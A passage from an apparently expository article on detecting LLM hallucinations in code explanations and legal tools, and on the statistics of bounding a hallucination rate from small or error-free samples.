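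They judged these scores by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen sound one. An ROC-AUC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect.

| | Best single score | All scores combined | Combined, without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review comments | 56.6% | 69.1% | 66% |
| Commit messages | 61.7% | 75.3% | 75% |

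Combining the scores clearly helped, and leaving out the reference made the results only slightly worse. But the team chose the weights to fit its own labelled examples, so the combination may do worse on new text. It was about 82% accurate on review comments. Calling every comment hallucinated would have scored about the same, because the researchers had excluded the comments they found uninformative or couldn't decide on.

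Confidence is a weak signal partly because models tend to assign high confidence to words that already appear in the code. In one case, Qwen2.5 pointlessly suggested passing a setting called `tlsClientConfig` to a function that already received it. Llama 3.1, which the researchers used to measure confidence here, still gave the name a high score.

Even a perfect groundedness judge would pass the outdated claim about accounting's monthly import, and would flag a true claim if the supporting file weren't in the prompt.

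### Looking for contradictions between answers

A model that is making something up may give a different answer each time. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this idea. As Nguyen Tung and colleagues describe it, the method asks the model the same question several times and measures how well the new answers agree with the original. If a model attributes the 1900 special case to a spreadsheet in one answer, a customer request in the next and a historical calendar in a third, at least some of those reasons are probably invented.

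Asking the same question again often produces much the same answer, however, including the same mistake. Nguyen Tung and colleagues therefore change the program. Their method, MetaReJ, checks explanations of bug fixes in four steps:

1. It rewrites the buggy program in several ways. Some versions keep the same behaviour and the same bug, while others behave differently. The available tests help to confirm which is which.
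2. It reminds the model of its original fix and asks how to fix each new version.
3. It asks the same model whether each new explanation also applies to the original program.
4. It counts the answers that break one of two rules, which the researchers call metamorphic relations. An explanation for an equivalent program should apply to the original, and an explanation for a non-equivalent program should not.

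Take the bug in the Java library where a function returned stored text without checking that there was any. Two of its lines matter here:

```java
if (_inputStart >= 0) return _inputBuffer;
if (!_hasSegments) return _currentSegment;
```

The bug is in the second line, because `_currentSegment` may hold nothing. For an equivalent program, MetaReJ rewrites the function as nested if-else blocks. For a non-equivalent one, it changes `>=` to `>` in the first line, which introduces a different fault. ReInFix had explained the original bug correctly and ThinkRepair had not. Their answers were:

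| Does the explanation apply to the original? | Expected | ReInFix | ThinkRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation for the nested version | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explanation for the version with `>` | No | No | Yes |
| Share of answers that break a rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |

ThinkRepair gave the same reasoning for the nested version as in its original explanation, but denied that this reasoning applied to the original program. MetaReJ uses five programs of each type, counts "not sure" as half a violation, and flags the original explanation if the score is above 0.5.

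To test the method, Nguyen Tung and colleagues collected 1,756 explanations from three repair systems. Two programmers labelled each one (kappa 0.78), and a third helped settle disagreements. They found 69.3% incorrect. This rate is out of date because ThinkRepair and MORepair used CodeLlama 13B, a small model from 2023, and ReInFix used GPT-4o, from 2024.

The table compares MetaReJ with SelfCheckGPT, MetaQA and DrHall. MetaQA rewords the explanation and checks whether the new versions still hold, and DrHall asks the model whether its statement is untrue. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

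| Method | ThinkRepair | ReInFix | MORepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 89%, 38% | 92%, 9% | 84%, 11% |
| MetaQA | 87%, 37% | 72%, 27% | 70%, 48% |
| DrHall | 87%, 98% | 72%, 19% | 75%, 45% |
| MetaReJ | 96%, 72% | 88%, 50% | 91%, 70% |

High precision is easy to achieve when most explanations are wrong. Of ThinkRepair's explanations, 87.5% were incorrect, so flagging all of them would give a precision of 87.5% and perfect recall. DrHall came close to doing that, and passed essentially none of the correct ones. MetaReJ passed between 72% and 91% of the correct explanations, depending on the system, so its advantage is real. (For MORepair, its recall and specificity imply a precision of about 86%, not the reported 91%.)

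Both rules were necessary. With equivalent programs alone, MetaReJ caught only 11% to 31% of the incorrect explanations, perhaps because a model that tends to answer "yes" never breaks that rule. With non-equivalent programs alone, it accepted only 9% to 45% of the correct ones.

Surprisingly, MetaReJ got worse when Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, answered the questions in the third step. The researchers reason that an outside model adds its own errors, whereas a contradiction in the original model's answers is direct evidence of confusion. MetaReJ used about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per explanation, roughly ten times as many as Atlassian's direct request. It isn't clear that the extra computation is worthwhile, because the researchers didn't test the obvious alternative of showing a strong model the program and asking whether the explanation is correct.

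### Why a consistent model can still be wrong

MetaReJ most often missed an incorrect explanation because the model repeated its mistake. In one case, a Java function that generates random text did not check whether the list of allowed characters was empty. ThinkRepair's explanation instead attributed the bug to a condition that tests whether two numbers are both zero, and proposed testing whether either is zero.

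MetaReJ reordered some of the function's checks without changing its behaviour. ThinkRepair gave the same wrong explanation and indicated that it applied to the original, as the first rule requires. MetaReJ then deleted the condition. ThinkRepair gave a different explanation and indicated that this one did not apply to the original, as the second rule requires. Its answers were consistent with both rules even though its diagnosis was wrong.

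Repeated sampling reveals only errors that vary between answers. If a model consistently misinterprets a program, every answer will contain the same error. For example, a function might deliberately treat 1900 as a leap year, although it was not one. A model might call this special case a mistake however often someone asks, and however they rearrange the function.

This also undermines Nguyen Tung and colleagues' theoretical claim that the violation score is a lower limit on the probability that an explanation is wrong. The claim assumes that a model able to explain a bug correctly can also answer the easier follow-up questions. That is roughly true, but correct explanations still had an average score of 0.10, so the limit doesn't strictly hold. A low score was never meant to show that an explanation is right, and a few incorrect explanations scored far below their average of 0.73.

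### Changing the code to see if the explanation changes

Khatib, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining LLMs Ability to Summarize Code Through Mutation-Analysis*, also alter programs, but they test whether a model describes the code it is given or the code it would have predicted. They ask the model to explain a program, make a small change that affects the program's behaviour (a mutation), and ask for another explanation in a fresh session. A person then compares the two explanations, and the model passes if they reveal the change.

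One of their programs stores numbers in a heap, a structure that keeps the smallest item first:

```python
def get_min(self):
    if not self.heap:
        return None
    return self.heap[0]
```

The team changed `heap[0]` to `heap[-1]`, so the function returned the last item instead of the first. GPT-4 described both versions as returning the smallest element, presumably because it relied on the function's name and on what such functions normally do. In another program, the team changed a division to a multiplication, and GPT-4 still described a division.

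On 12 programs written mostly by GPT-4, GPT-4's success rate fell from 76.5% for single functions to 17.3% for programs that run several tasks at once. The type of change and its position in the code made no significant difference overall. On 50 short programs written by people, with three mutations each, GPT-4 revealed 49.3% of the changes and GPT-5.2 revealed 85.3%. In nearly half of its successes, GPT-5.2 also pointed out that the altered code was wrong.

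An explanation can also fail this test because it is too general to mention the altered detail, so GPT-4's result doesn't mean that half of its explanations were false. "This function sorts a list" is a reasonable description of a sorting function, but it will probably stay the same after a small change. A short summary might therefore do badly on the test and still be useful to a busy reader.

The improvement between models is large, and the models were tested on the same programs with the same prompts. But most of the programs were single functions, and Khatib and colleagues expect GPT-5.2 to do worse on larger ones. Only one researcher classified all the results for the human-written programs, although two had agreed on 96.6% of the earlier cases.

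Mutation is better suited to comparing models than to checking one explanation before a developer sees it, because a model that detects most changes could still misdescribe the next function. The method also needs people to compare the texts, which limits how often anyone can use it.

### Reasons that nobody recorded

None of these methods can confirm a reason that exists only in someone's memory. Suppose an explanation correctly says that auditors need the 1900 special case once a year. A judge rating the explanation can only assess whether this sounds plausible. A groundedness judge should flag it as unsupported. Asking the model again might produce the same reason or a different one, but neither would show what the developers intended. Mutating the function tests whether a model can identify what the code does, and the code would do the same thing whatever the developers' reason for writing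 it.

A model might sometimes guess an unrecorded reason correctly. For example, some well-known spreadsheet programs treat 1900 as a leap year, so a model could suggest from general knowledge that code doing the same is meant to match them. Somebody would still have to ask a maintainer or find a record to confirm it.

Some evidence suggests that the wider purpose of code is harder to judge. Robinson and Kummerfeld included a dataset whose references explain a function's role in the whole project. LLM ratings agreed less with people's ratings on this dataset than on the others, though it was small. People also have difficulty when they lack the necessary evidence. For more than 40% of the review comments by two of the three models, Liu and colleagues' annotators could not decide whether the comment was hallucinated, often because the answer lay outside the code change they could see.

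### What a filter leaves behind

When a judge filters explanations, developers see only the ones it passes. If *p* is the share of explanations that are hallucinated before filtering, *s* the judge's sensitivity, and *f* the share of sound explanations it wrongly flags, then the share of hallucinated explanations among those that remain is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The formula divides the hallucinated explanations that get through by all the explanations that get through. For the IBM judge, which wrongly flagged 3 of 17 sound explanations, it gives the earlier estimates of about 1.5% and 6%. The table shows the counts behind these estimates for 1,000 explanations, 10% of them hallucinated, and the number of sound explanations that the judge would withhold.

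| | Judge catches 8 of 9 | Judge catches 52% |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated explanations shown | 11 | 48 |
| Sound explanations shown | 741 | 741 |
| Hallucinated share of those shown | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| Sound explanations withheld | 159 | 159 |

Even with the better judge, nearly two-thirds of the withheld explanations would have been sound. That may be acceptable when the developer can fall back on an ordinary description of the code, as in the IBM system, but it would be harder to justify if the alternative were no explanation at all.

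The share of hallucinated explanations left after filtering also depends heavily on the share at the start. If half of the raw explanations were hallucinated, the better judge would leave about 12% among those shown. Of the 1,756 bug-fix explanations MetaReJ checked, 69% were incorrect, and removing everything it flagged would have lowered that share to about 49%.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Two judges that each missed 20% of hallucinations independently would together miss 4%, but two that missed the same ones would still miss 20%. When Tantithamthavorn and colleagues averaged the scores from their four prompts with Gemini 3, the F1 was 0.81, lower than the 0.85 from the best prompt alone. A different model, or a check against different evidence, might add more than another prompt.

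Filtering also changes which errors remain. A filter is likely to remove an obvious contradiction but will probably miss a plausible reason taken from an outdated pull request. The hallucinations that reach developers may therefore be harder to spot than those in the model's unfiltered output, and people's success at catching ordinary errors could overstate how many of the remaining ones they would notice.

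## What does finding no hallucinations in a small sample prove?

The maintainers in Nevo and colleagues' study reported no hallucinations in the insights they read. Suppose that they missed none and that the insights were independent, meaning that a hallucination in one didn't change the chance of a hallucination in another. Neither assumption is safe, but making both gives the most favorable reading of the result and keeps the mathematics simple.

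Finding no hallucinations in a small sample doesn't mean that the system never hallucinates. Similarly, someone who rolls a die five times has a 40% chance of seeing no six.

### How high could the true rate be?

Let *p* be the true share of insights that contain a hallucination. The chance that one insight is sound is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* insights in a study are sound is

(1 − p)^n

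If 5% of a system's insights contain a hallucination, a study of 24 insights has a 29% chance of finding none (0.95^24). A study of 60 has a 4.6% chance.

To get an upper bound, we look for the highest rate at which a clean sample would still not be too surprising. By convention, "too surprising" means a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

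This is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small.

| Insights, all sound | Upper bound on the true rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The IBM study covered between 24 and 60 snippets, so the upper bound on its hallucination rate is between 11.7% (for 24 snippets) and 4.9% (for 60). The bound would be higher if the system's LLM judge withheld some of the insights. If about three-quarters passed, as estimated earlier, the maintainers would have seen between 18 and 45 insights, and the bound would be between 15.3% and 6.4%.

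The study also had little power to tell a good system from a mediocre one. The lower of the two earlier estimates for the filtered system is that 1.5% of the insights developers saw contained a hallucination. At that rate, a sample of 24 insights would contain no hallucinations 70% of the time, and a sample of 60 would contain none 40% of the time. At the higher estimate of 6%, the chances are 23% and 2%. The study could be expected to detect the difference only if its sample size was near the top of the possible range.

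The same formula gives the number of cases a team must check to support a particular hallucination rate, provided that none of them contains a hallucination.

| Rate to rule out | Cases needed | Checking time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 3 hours |
| 1% or more | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 150 hours |

The programmers in Nguyen Tung and colleagues' study needed three minutes to check each bug-fix explanation. A small team could therefore check enough explanations to support a claim of "under 5%", but supporting "under 0.1%" would take one person about a month of full-time checking.

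These are minimum sample sizes, and a system whose true hallucination rate is below the limit may still fail. For a limit of 1%, a system with a true rate of 0.5% would get through 299 cases without a hallucination only 22% of the time. Even with a true rate of 0.1%, it would produce at least one hallucination in about a quarter of such tests.

### A rule from medicine

The approximation 3/*n* is known as the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized it in a 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatal accident.

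Another of their examples is a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients had such a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the standard agent's. The standard agent would also have caused no reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time, so the report is hardly evidence that the new one is safer.

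Twelve years later, keyhole surgery was spreading quickly, and some surgeons claimed that none of their patients had died or suffered complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule by applying it to well-known published series of appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Even so, the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature or even irresponsible to declare an operation "the method of choice" based on one such study.

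They also warned against the opposite mistake of taking a small series' high upper bound to mean that its patients faced a greater risk. The bound is high because a small series contains little information. Likewise, an upper bound of 11.7% for the IBM system would not be evidence that it hallucinates often.

### Why software may give a different bound

For 0 out of 60, a statistics program may give an upper limit of 6.0% instead of 4.9%, although both are called 95% limits.

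An ordinary 95% interval is two-sided, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no events, the true rate can't be below the bottom of the interval, which is zero, so only the 2.5% chance of error at the top remains. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a guide to the company's Prism software, explains that such an interval gives 97.5% confidence. Prism keeps the two-sided limit so that results with zero events are comparable with other results. A user who wants the one-sided 95% bound has to ask for a 90% interval.

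The two-sided version of the rule is about 3.7/*n*. For 24 clean cases, the exact two-sided upper bound is 14.2%, compared with 11.7% for the one-sided bound. Either is defensible if it is clearly labelled. The one-sided bound suits the question of how high the hallucination rate could be, while the two-sided interval is better for comparing a clean sample with one that contains a few hallucinations.

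A more serious error comes from the plus-or-minus formula in most introductory courses, which takes the observed rate r and adds and subtracts

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

When r is 0, everything under the square root is also 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, whether the researcher checked three explanations or three thousand. Bowyer and colleagues point out that this wrongly suggests certainty. They ran into this problem when they applied the formula to models' scores on a benchmark with 20 questions. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeated samples from the data, can't help either, because any sample drawn from 60 zeros is also all zeros.

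The formula also does badly away from the extremes. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They prefer the Wilson interval, but with zero events the exact interval gives a similar result. For 0 out of 24, the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval is 13.8% with the Wilson method and 14.2% with the exact method.

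### The worst case is not the best guess

The 95% confidence level for an upper bound of 4.9% describes how reliable the method is. If many teams ran such studies and calculated their bounds this way, at least 95% of the bounds would be above the true rate. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 4.9%. To give a probability for the rate itself, we have to use the Bayesian approach, which starts with a view of which rates were plausible before the study, called the prior.

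Beta distributions are convenient priors for the hallucination rate. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior carries about as much information as having already checked *a* + *b* explanations and found hallucinations in *a* of them. If the next *n* explanations contain no hallucinations, the distribution becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*), and the mean estimate of the rate is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

Researchers who want to assume as little as possible commonly use one of two priors. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight near 0% and 100%. The table also includes a sceptic who expects a rate of about 20%, as firmly as if they had seen 4 hallucinated explanations out of 20.

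| Prior | 0 of 24: average estimate | 0 of 24: 95% limit | 0 of 60: average estimate | 0 of 60: 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.8% | 11.3% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Jeffreys | 2.0% | 7.6% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Sceptical | 9.1% | 17.0% | 5.0% | 9.5% |

The uniform prior gives nearly the same upper limit as the rule of three, but the Jeffreys prior, which is supposed to be just as neutral, gives a limit about a third lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback centre their argument in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* on this disagreement. They could bring the limit as close to zero as they liked by choosing among the priors that statisticians call noninformative. These priors are also implausible, because each gives a 50% chance that the rate is above one half, which nobody would believe about serious reactions to a contrast agent.

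Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend that analysts use their prior knowledge. For the new contrast agent, they chose a prior with an average risk of 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the average fell to 0.022% and the 95% limit to 0.11%, far below the 1.8% from the rule of three. When they varied how strongly the prior was tied to the old agent's risk, the limit never rose above 0.4%.

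That reassuring answer comes mostly from the assumption that the new agent resembles the old one. Background knowledge can also raise the limit, as the sceptical prior in the table shows. That prior is defensible, since Liu and colleagues found hallucinations in 14% to 22% of commit messages, although small models wrote those messages and no judge filtered them. Readers will disagree about which prior suits a new explanation system, but they can each apply their own if the paper states how many explanations people checked.

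Winkler and colleagues also show that using a cautious upper bound for an error rate can lead people to underestimate a risk. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. If her parents had used the rule of three's upper bound for the false-alarm rate, they would have put the chance that she had the disorder at about 2%. With the paper's average estimate, it was about 5%. The upper bound gives a lower chance because a positive result is weaker evidence of the disorder when false alarms are more common. Similarly, a team that assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate for an LLM judge could take its warnings less seriously than it should.

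In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest 2/(5*n*) as a single best guess that doesn't require choosing a prior. This gives 1.7% for 24 clean cases and 0.7% for 60. They recommend it for comparing treatments, but that use is risky. In one of their examples, the national risk of a preventable death is 1%, and a hospital with a new procedure has had no preventable deaths among 50 patients. Their formula gives 0.8%, which they take as a sign of improvement. But the hospital would have had a 61% chance of seeing no deaths even if the new procedure had changed nothing.

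### A few hallucinations instead of none

In a small sample, finding no hallucinations is statistically close to finding one. Korn, Bartel and colleagues (2026) provide a good comparison in *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, because their samples were about as large as the IBM study's could have been. They had GPT-5.4 mini read the source code of two programs and write requirements, which are short statements of what the software should do. One program was a student project for hiring drivers, and the other was the desktop version of Mattermost, a messaging application.

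PhD students then judged whether the code did what each requirement described, with the help of excerpts picked out by another AI agent. Korn and colleagues counted a requirement as hallucinated if the model had presented it as implemented and the evaluator disagreed. The exact two-sided intervals below are not in the paper.

| Program | Hallucinated requirements | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
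| Student project | 6 of 58 | 10.3% | 3.9% to 21.2% |
| Mattermost | 1 of 56 | 1.8% | 0.05% to 9.6% |
| Both | 7 of 114 | 6.1% | 2.5% to 12.2% |

The observed rate for the student project is almost six times as high as Mattermost's, and Korn and colleagues suggest that Mattermost's better-maintained code may have helped the model. But the intervals overlap widely, and if the true rates were equal, a gap at least this unlikely would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The researchers also caution that seven hallucinations are too few to generalise from.

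If the model had not produced its one hallucination about Mattermost, the result would have been 0 out of 56, and the researchers could have written that the model's requirements were free from hallucinations. But the one-sided upper bound on the hallucination rate would have fallen only from 8.2% to 5.2%. In a sample of this size, two systems may well be equally good even if one produces a hallucination and the other produces none.

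### Per claim or per explanation?

A hallucination rate also depends on what the researchers count. If each claim in an explanation has a 2% chance of being hallucinated, independently of the others, an explanation with five claims has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one:

1 − 0.98^5 = 0.096

"98% of claims are sound" and "nearly one explanation in ten contains a hallucination" can therefore describe the same system.

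*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports both rates for eight systems that answer legal questions. Each system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), meaning it searches for relevant documents and passes them to an LLM with the question. The table shows results for three of the systems on 149 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. A claim counts as hallucinated if the evidence contradicts it or doesn't support it.

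| System | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, keyword search | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4, search by meaning | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% |
| Mixtral, search by meaning | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% |

GPT-5 hallucinated a third as often per claim as Mixtral, a much weaker model, but it wrote three times as much, so their rates per answer were almost equal. The rate per claim is fairer for comparing models that write at different lengths, while the rate per answer is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether an answer needs correcting.

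The simple formula would predict hallucinations in about 24% of GPT-5's answers. The real figure was lower, partly because hallucinated claims tended to occur in the same answers. Half of the 30 affected answers contained more than one.

Counting claims instead of insights can make a result with no hallucinations look better without adding any evidence. Suppose maintainers check 60 insights with five claims each and find no hallucinations. They can report an upper bound of 4.9% of insights or, since they have checked 300 claims, 1.0% of claims. If claims are independent, the two bounds are equivalent, because a 1.0% rate per claim produces a 4.9% rate per five-claim insight. Readers who see only the smaller number may apply it to whole explanations.

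### A clean result that did not last

Das and colleagues also tested questions that rest on a false premise, such as one asking how companies should submit their assessments to a public registry that the GDPR doesn't require. The system with GPT-5 and keyword search gave no hallucinated answers to the 8 false-premise questions about the GDPR or the 5 about a national civil code. The researchers warned that these samples were too small to rely on.

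The system was then tested on questions written by an outside legal expert. It hallucinated on 31% of the false-premise questions about the GDPR and 32% of those about the civil code, or about 18 of 57 in total.

With no hallucinations in 8 cases and none in 5, the upper bounds on the hallucination rate are 31% and 45%, so neither result was as reassuring as it looked. For all 13 cases together the bound is 21%, and the later rate of 32% was well above it. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a system with a true rate of 32% would have less than a 1% chance of answering all 13 questions without a hallucination. The expert's questions were probably harder in some way. The same system's overall rate on the civil code also rose, from 8% to 34%.

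The rule of three assumes that future cases will resemble the ones in the sample, so the bound for the IBM system applies to snippets chosen at random from those six repositories. A team with older code or a messier project history could see a higher hallucination rate, and a larger sample from the same six repositories would not reveal it.

### Testing tools that vendors called hallucination-free

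Companies selling legal research tools made a similar claim, which outsiders then tested. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content in Westlaw, its legal database. Both companies' tools used RAG.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) assembled 202 legal queries. They wrote or adapted 162 and copied the other 40 word for word, 20 from an existing legal benchmark and 20 from bar exam practice questions. They registered the queries publicly before the evaluation so that they couldn't pick questions the tools were known to get wrong. The set had 80 general research questions, 70 about particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 22 with a false premise and 30 about simple facts. They ran the queries between March and May 2024 and scored every answer by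 hand. A fourth person independently rescored 48 answers and agreed with the original scores on 85% of them (kappa 0.77).

They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. This definition is broader than Nevo and colleagues' because it includes factual errors as well as unsupported claims.

| Tool | Hallucinated answers | Average length in words |
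|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | about 17% | 219 |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 17% | 175 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 33% | 350 |

With 202 queries, the range of sampling uncertainty is roughly 12% to 23% for the lower rate and 27% to 40% for the higher one, both well above zero. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, and Magesh and colleagues note that this gave it more opportunities to include at least one hallucination.

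A much smaller test could have missed the problem. If a tool hallucinates on 17% of queries, the chance of seeing no hallucinations in ten queries is 16%. With 20 queries, the chance is about 2%.

The dispute was partly about definitions. LexisNexis's promise was true in a narrow sense, since its tool linked to real documents. But when Magesh and colleagues asked it for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it answered with a real case that a different judge had decided. A LexisNexis executive disputed the results in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, saying the company's own data suggested a much lower rate. That is possible, because the researchers included questions meant to probe for weaknesses, and lawyers' everyday queries may be easier. Yet the rates were also high on the general research questions, some of which came from bar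 exam preparation.

LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because it seems to cover older versions of the tools. The article also describes an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. Newer models aren't necessarily safer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models. It also mentions a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

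Those court cases prove that hallucinations still reach judges, but they can't replace a test like the one by Magesh and colleagues. The tracker counts only the filings in which somebody noticed a hallucination, and nobody knows the total number of AI-assisted filings. A study that finds no hallucinations but doesn't report its sample size has the same gap, because readers don't know how many explanations it checked.

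## How much weaker is the result when checkers miss errors and cases are related?

The upper bounds for a clean sample, 4.9% for 60 insights and 11.7% for 24, are valid only if the maintainers missed no errors and each insight was an independent test. Both assumptions are probably false, and the result is much weaker without them.

### When checkers miss errors

Suppose a share *p* of the insights contain a hallucination and the maintainers catch a share *s* of those. If they raise no false alarms, they flag any given insight with probability *ps*, so the chance that all *n* insights pass is (1 − *ps*)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the old bound divided by *s*:

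upper bound = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s

| Sensitivity of the checkers | Bound for 24 clean insights | Bound for 60 clean insights |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.7% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 14.7% | 6.1% |
| 61% | 19.2% | 8.0% |
| 40% | 29.3% | 12.2% |
| 20% | 58.7% | 24.4% |

Ignoring false alarms makes the bound slightly too high at worst, because maintainers who sometimes flagged sound insights too would have been even less likely to flag nothing.

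These sensitivities are only illustrations. The 61% comes from the programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study, not from maintainers. If maintainers caught fewer than about 12% of hallucinations, finding none in 24 insights would be compatible with all 24 containing one.

Measuring checkers' sensitivity gives only a rough estimate. If maintainers caught nine out of ten planted errors, their true sensitivity could be as low as 61% (the one-sided 95% lower limit). Dividing the upper limit on the error rate by this figure is cautious, but combining two 95% limits guarantees only 90% confidence.

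### When cases are related

Snippets from the same repository share code and project history, and often a reviewer. If a project's pull requests are full of vague or outdated claims, the model may go wrong on many of its snippets, but on none from a project with tidy records. If one maintainer skims the insights, every verdict from that repository becomes less reliable. Ten verdicts from one repository therefore usually provide less information than ten verdicts from ten repositories.

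The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the cases in one group are. It is 0 if two insights from the same repository are no more alike than two from different repositories, and 1 if each repository's insights are either all sound or all hallucinated.

To see what this does to a sample, let *v* be the variance of a single verdict. The variance of the total for *m* related verdicts is

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

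If the verdicts were independent, the variance would be only *mv*. The extra term comes from the pairs of verdicts within the group, which add to the variance because verdicts in the same group tend to agree. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of cases by it gives the effective sample size.

With 60 snippets, ten per repository and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. This reduces the effective sample size to about 21 and raises the upper bound from 4.9% to 13%. If the checkers also catch only 61% of hallucinations, the bound rises to about 21%, the same as for a perfect check of 12 independent insights.

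| ρ | Effective sample size | Bound if checkers miss nothing | Bound if they catch 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 41 | 7% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 9% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 21 | 13% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 24% | 39% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% | 64% |

If 24 snippets come from six repositories, four from each, and the correlation within a repository is ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size is 15. The upper bound on the error rate is then 18%, or 30% if checkers catch 61% of errors.

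Putting an effective sample size into the formula for clean samples is a conservative shortcut. For the 60 snippets with ρ = 0.2 and perfect checkers, it gives a bound of 13%. The exact bound would be 12% if some repositories had hallucinations at one fixed rate and the rest had none, and 9% if the rates varied more smoothly between repositories, following a beta distribution.

A study that found no hallucinations can't be used to estimate ρ. If all 60 insights are clean, there is no variation between repositories or within them, so the data fit any value of ρ and the estimate has to come from elsewhere. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers. The intraclass correlations by paper were 0.25 to 0.29 on a log-odds scale, which the design effect doesn't use. A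 rough conversion gives about 0.1 for whether a criticism was correct. The correlation for explanations of code could easily be higher or lower.

Checking more snippets from the same six repositories can't raise the effective sample size above 6/ρ, which is 30 when ρ = 0.2. Sampling one snippet from each of 60 repositories would give an effective sample size of 60.

### Correcting a count that isn't zero

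When an LLM judge does the checking, it usually flags something, and some of its flags are false alarms. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in medical screening. Let *r* be the share of explanations that the judge flags, and *f* the share of sound explanations that it wrongly flags (1 minus its specificity). The flags consist of hallucinations caught and false alarms:

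r = ps + (1 − p)f

Solving for the true rate gives

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

For the IBM judge, *s* is 8/9, or 0.889, and *f* is 3/17, or 0.176. Suppose it flags 250 of 1,000 new insights. The corrected rate is (0.250 − 0.176) / (0.889 − 0.176), or about 10%, which is less than half the raw rate of 25%. With this judge, the raw rate is too high unless more than about 61% of the insights contain a hallucination.

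Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to LLM judges and add a confidence interval. Their interval allows for chance in the explanations that the judge assessed and in the human-labelled examples that supply *s* and *f*. If the judge assessed *n* explanations, and people labelled *a* hallucinated and *b* sound examples, the variance of the corrected rate is roughly

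[r(1 − r)/n + p²s(1 − s)/a + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/b] / (s − f)²

With Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, the 95% interval for the IBM example runs from 0% to about 30%. About 97% of the variance comes from the 17 sound explanations used to estimate *f*, so having the judge assess another 10,000 insights would barely narrow the interval. Ten times as many labelled examples, with the same error rates, would narrow it to between 1% and 18%.

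In simulations, Lee and colleagues used a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones. With 200 human labels and 1,000 judged answers, their interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except at the few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out.

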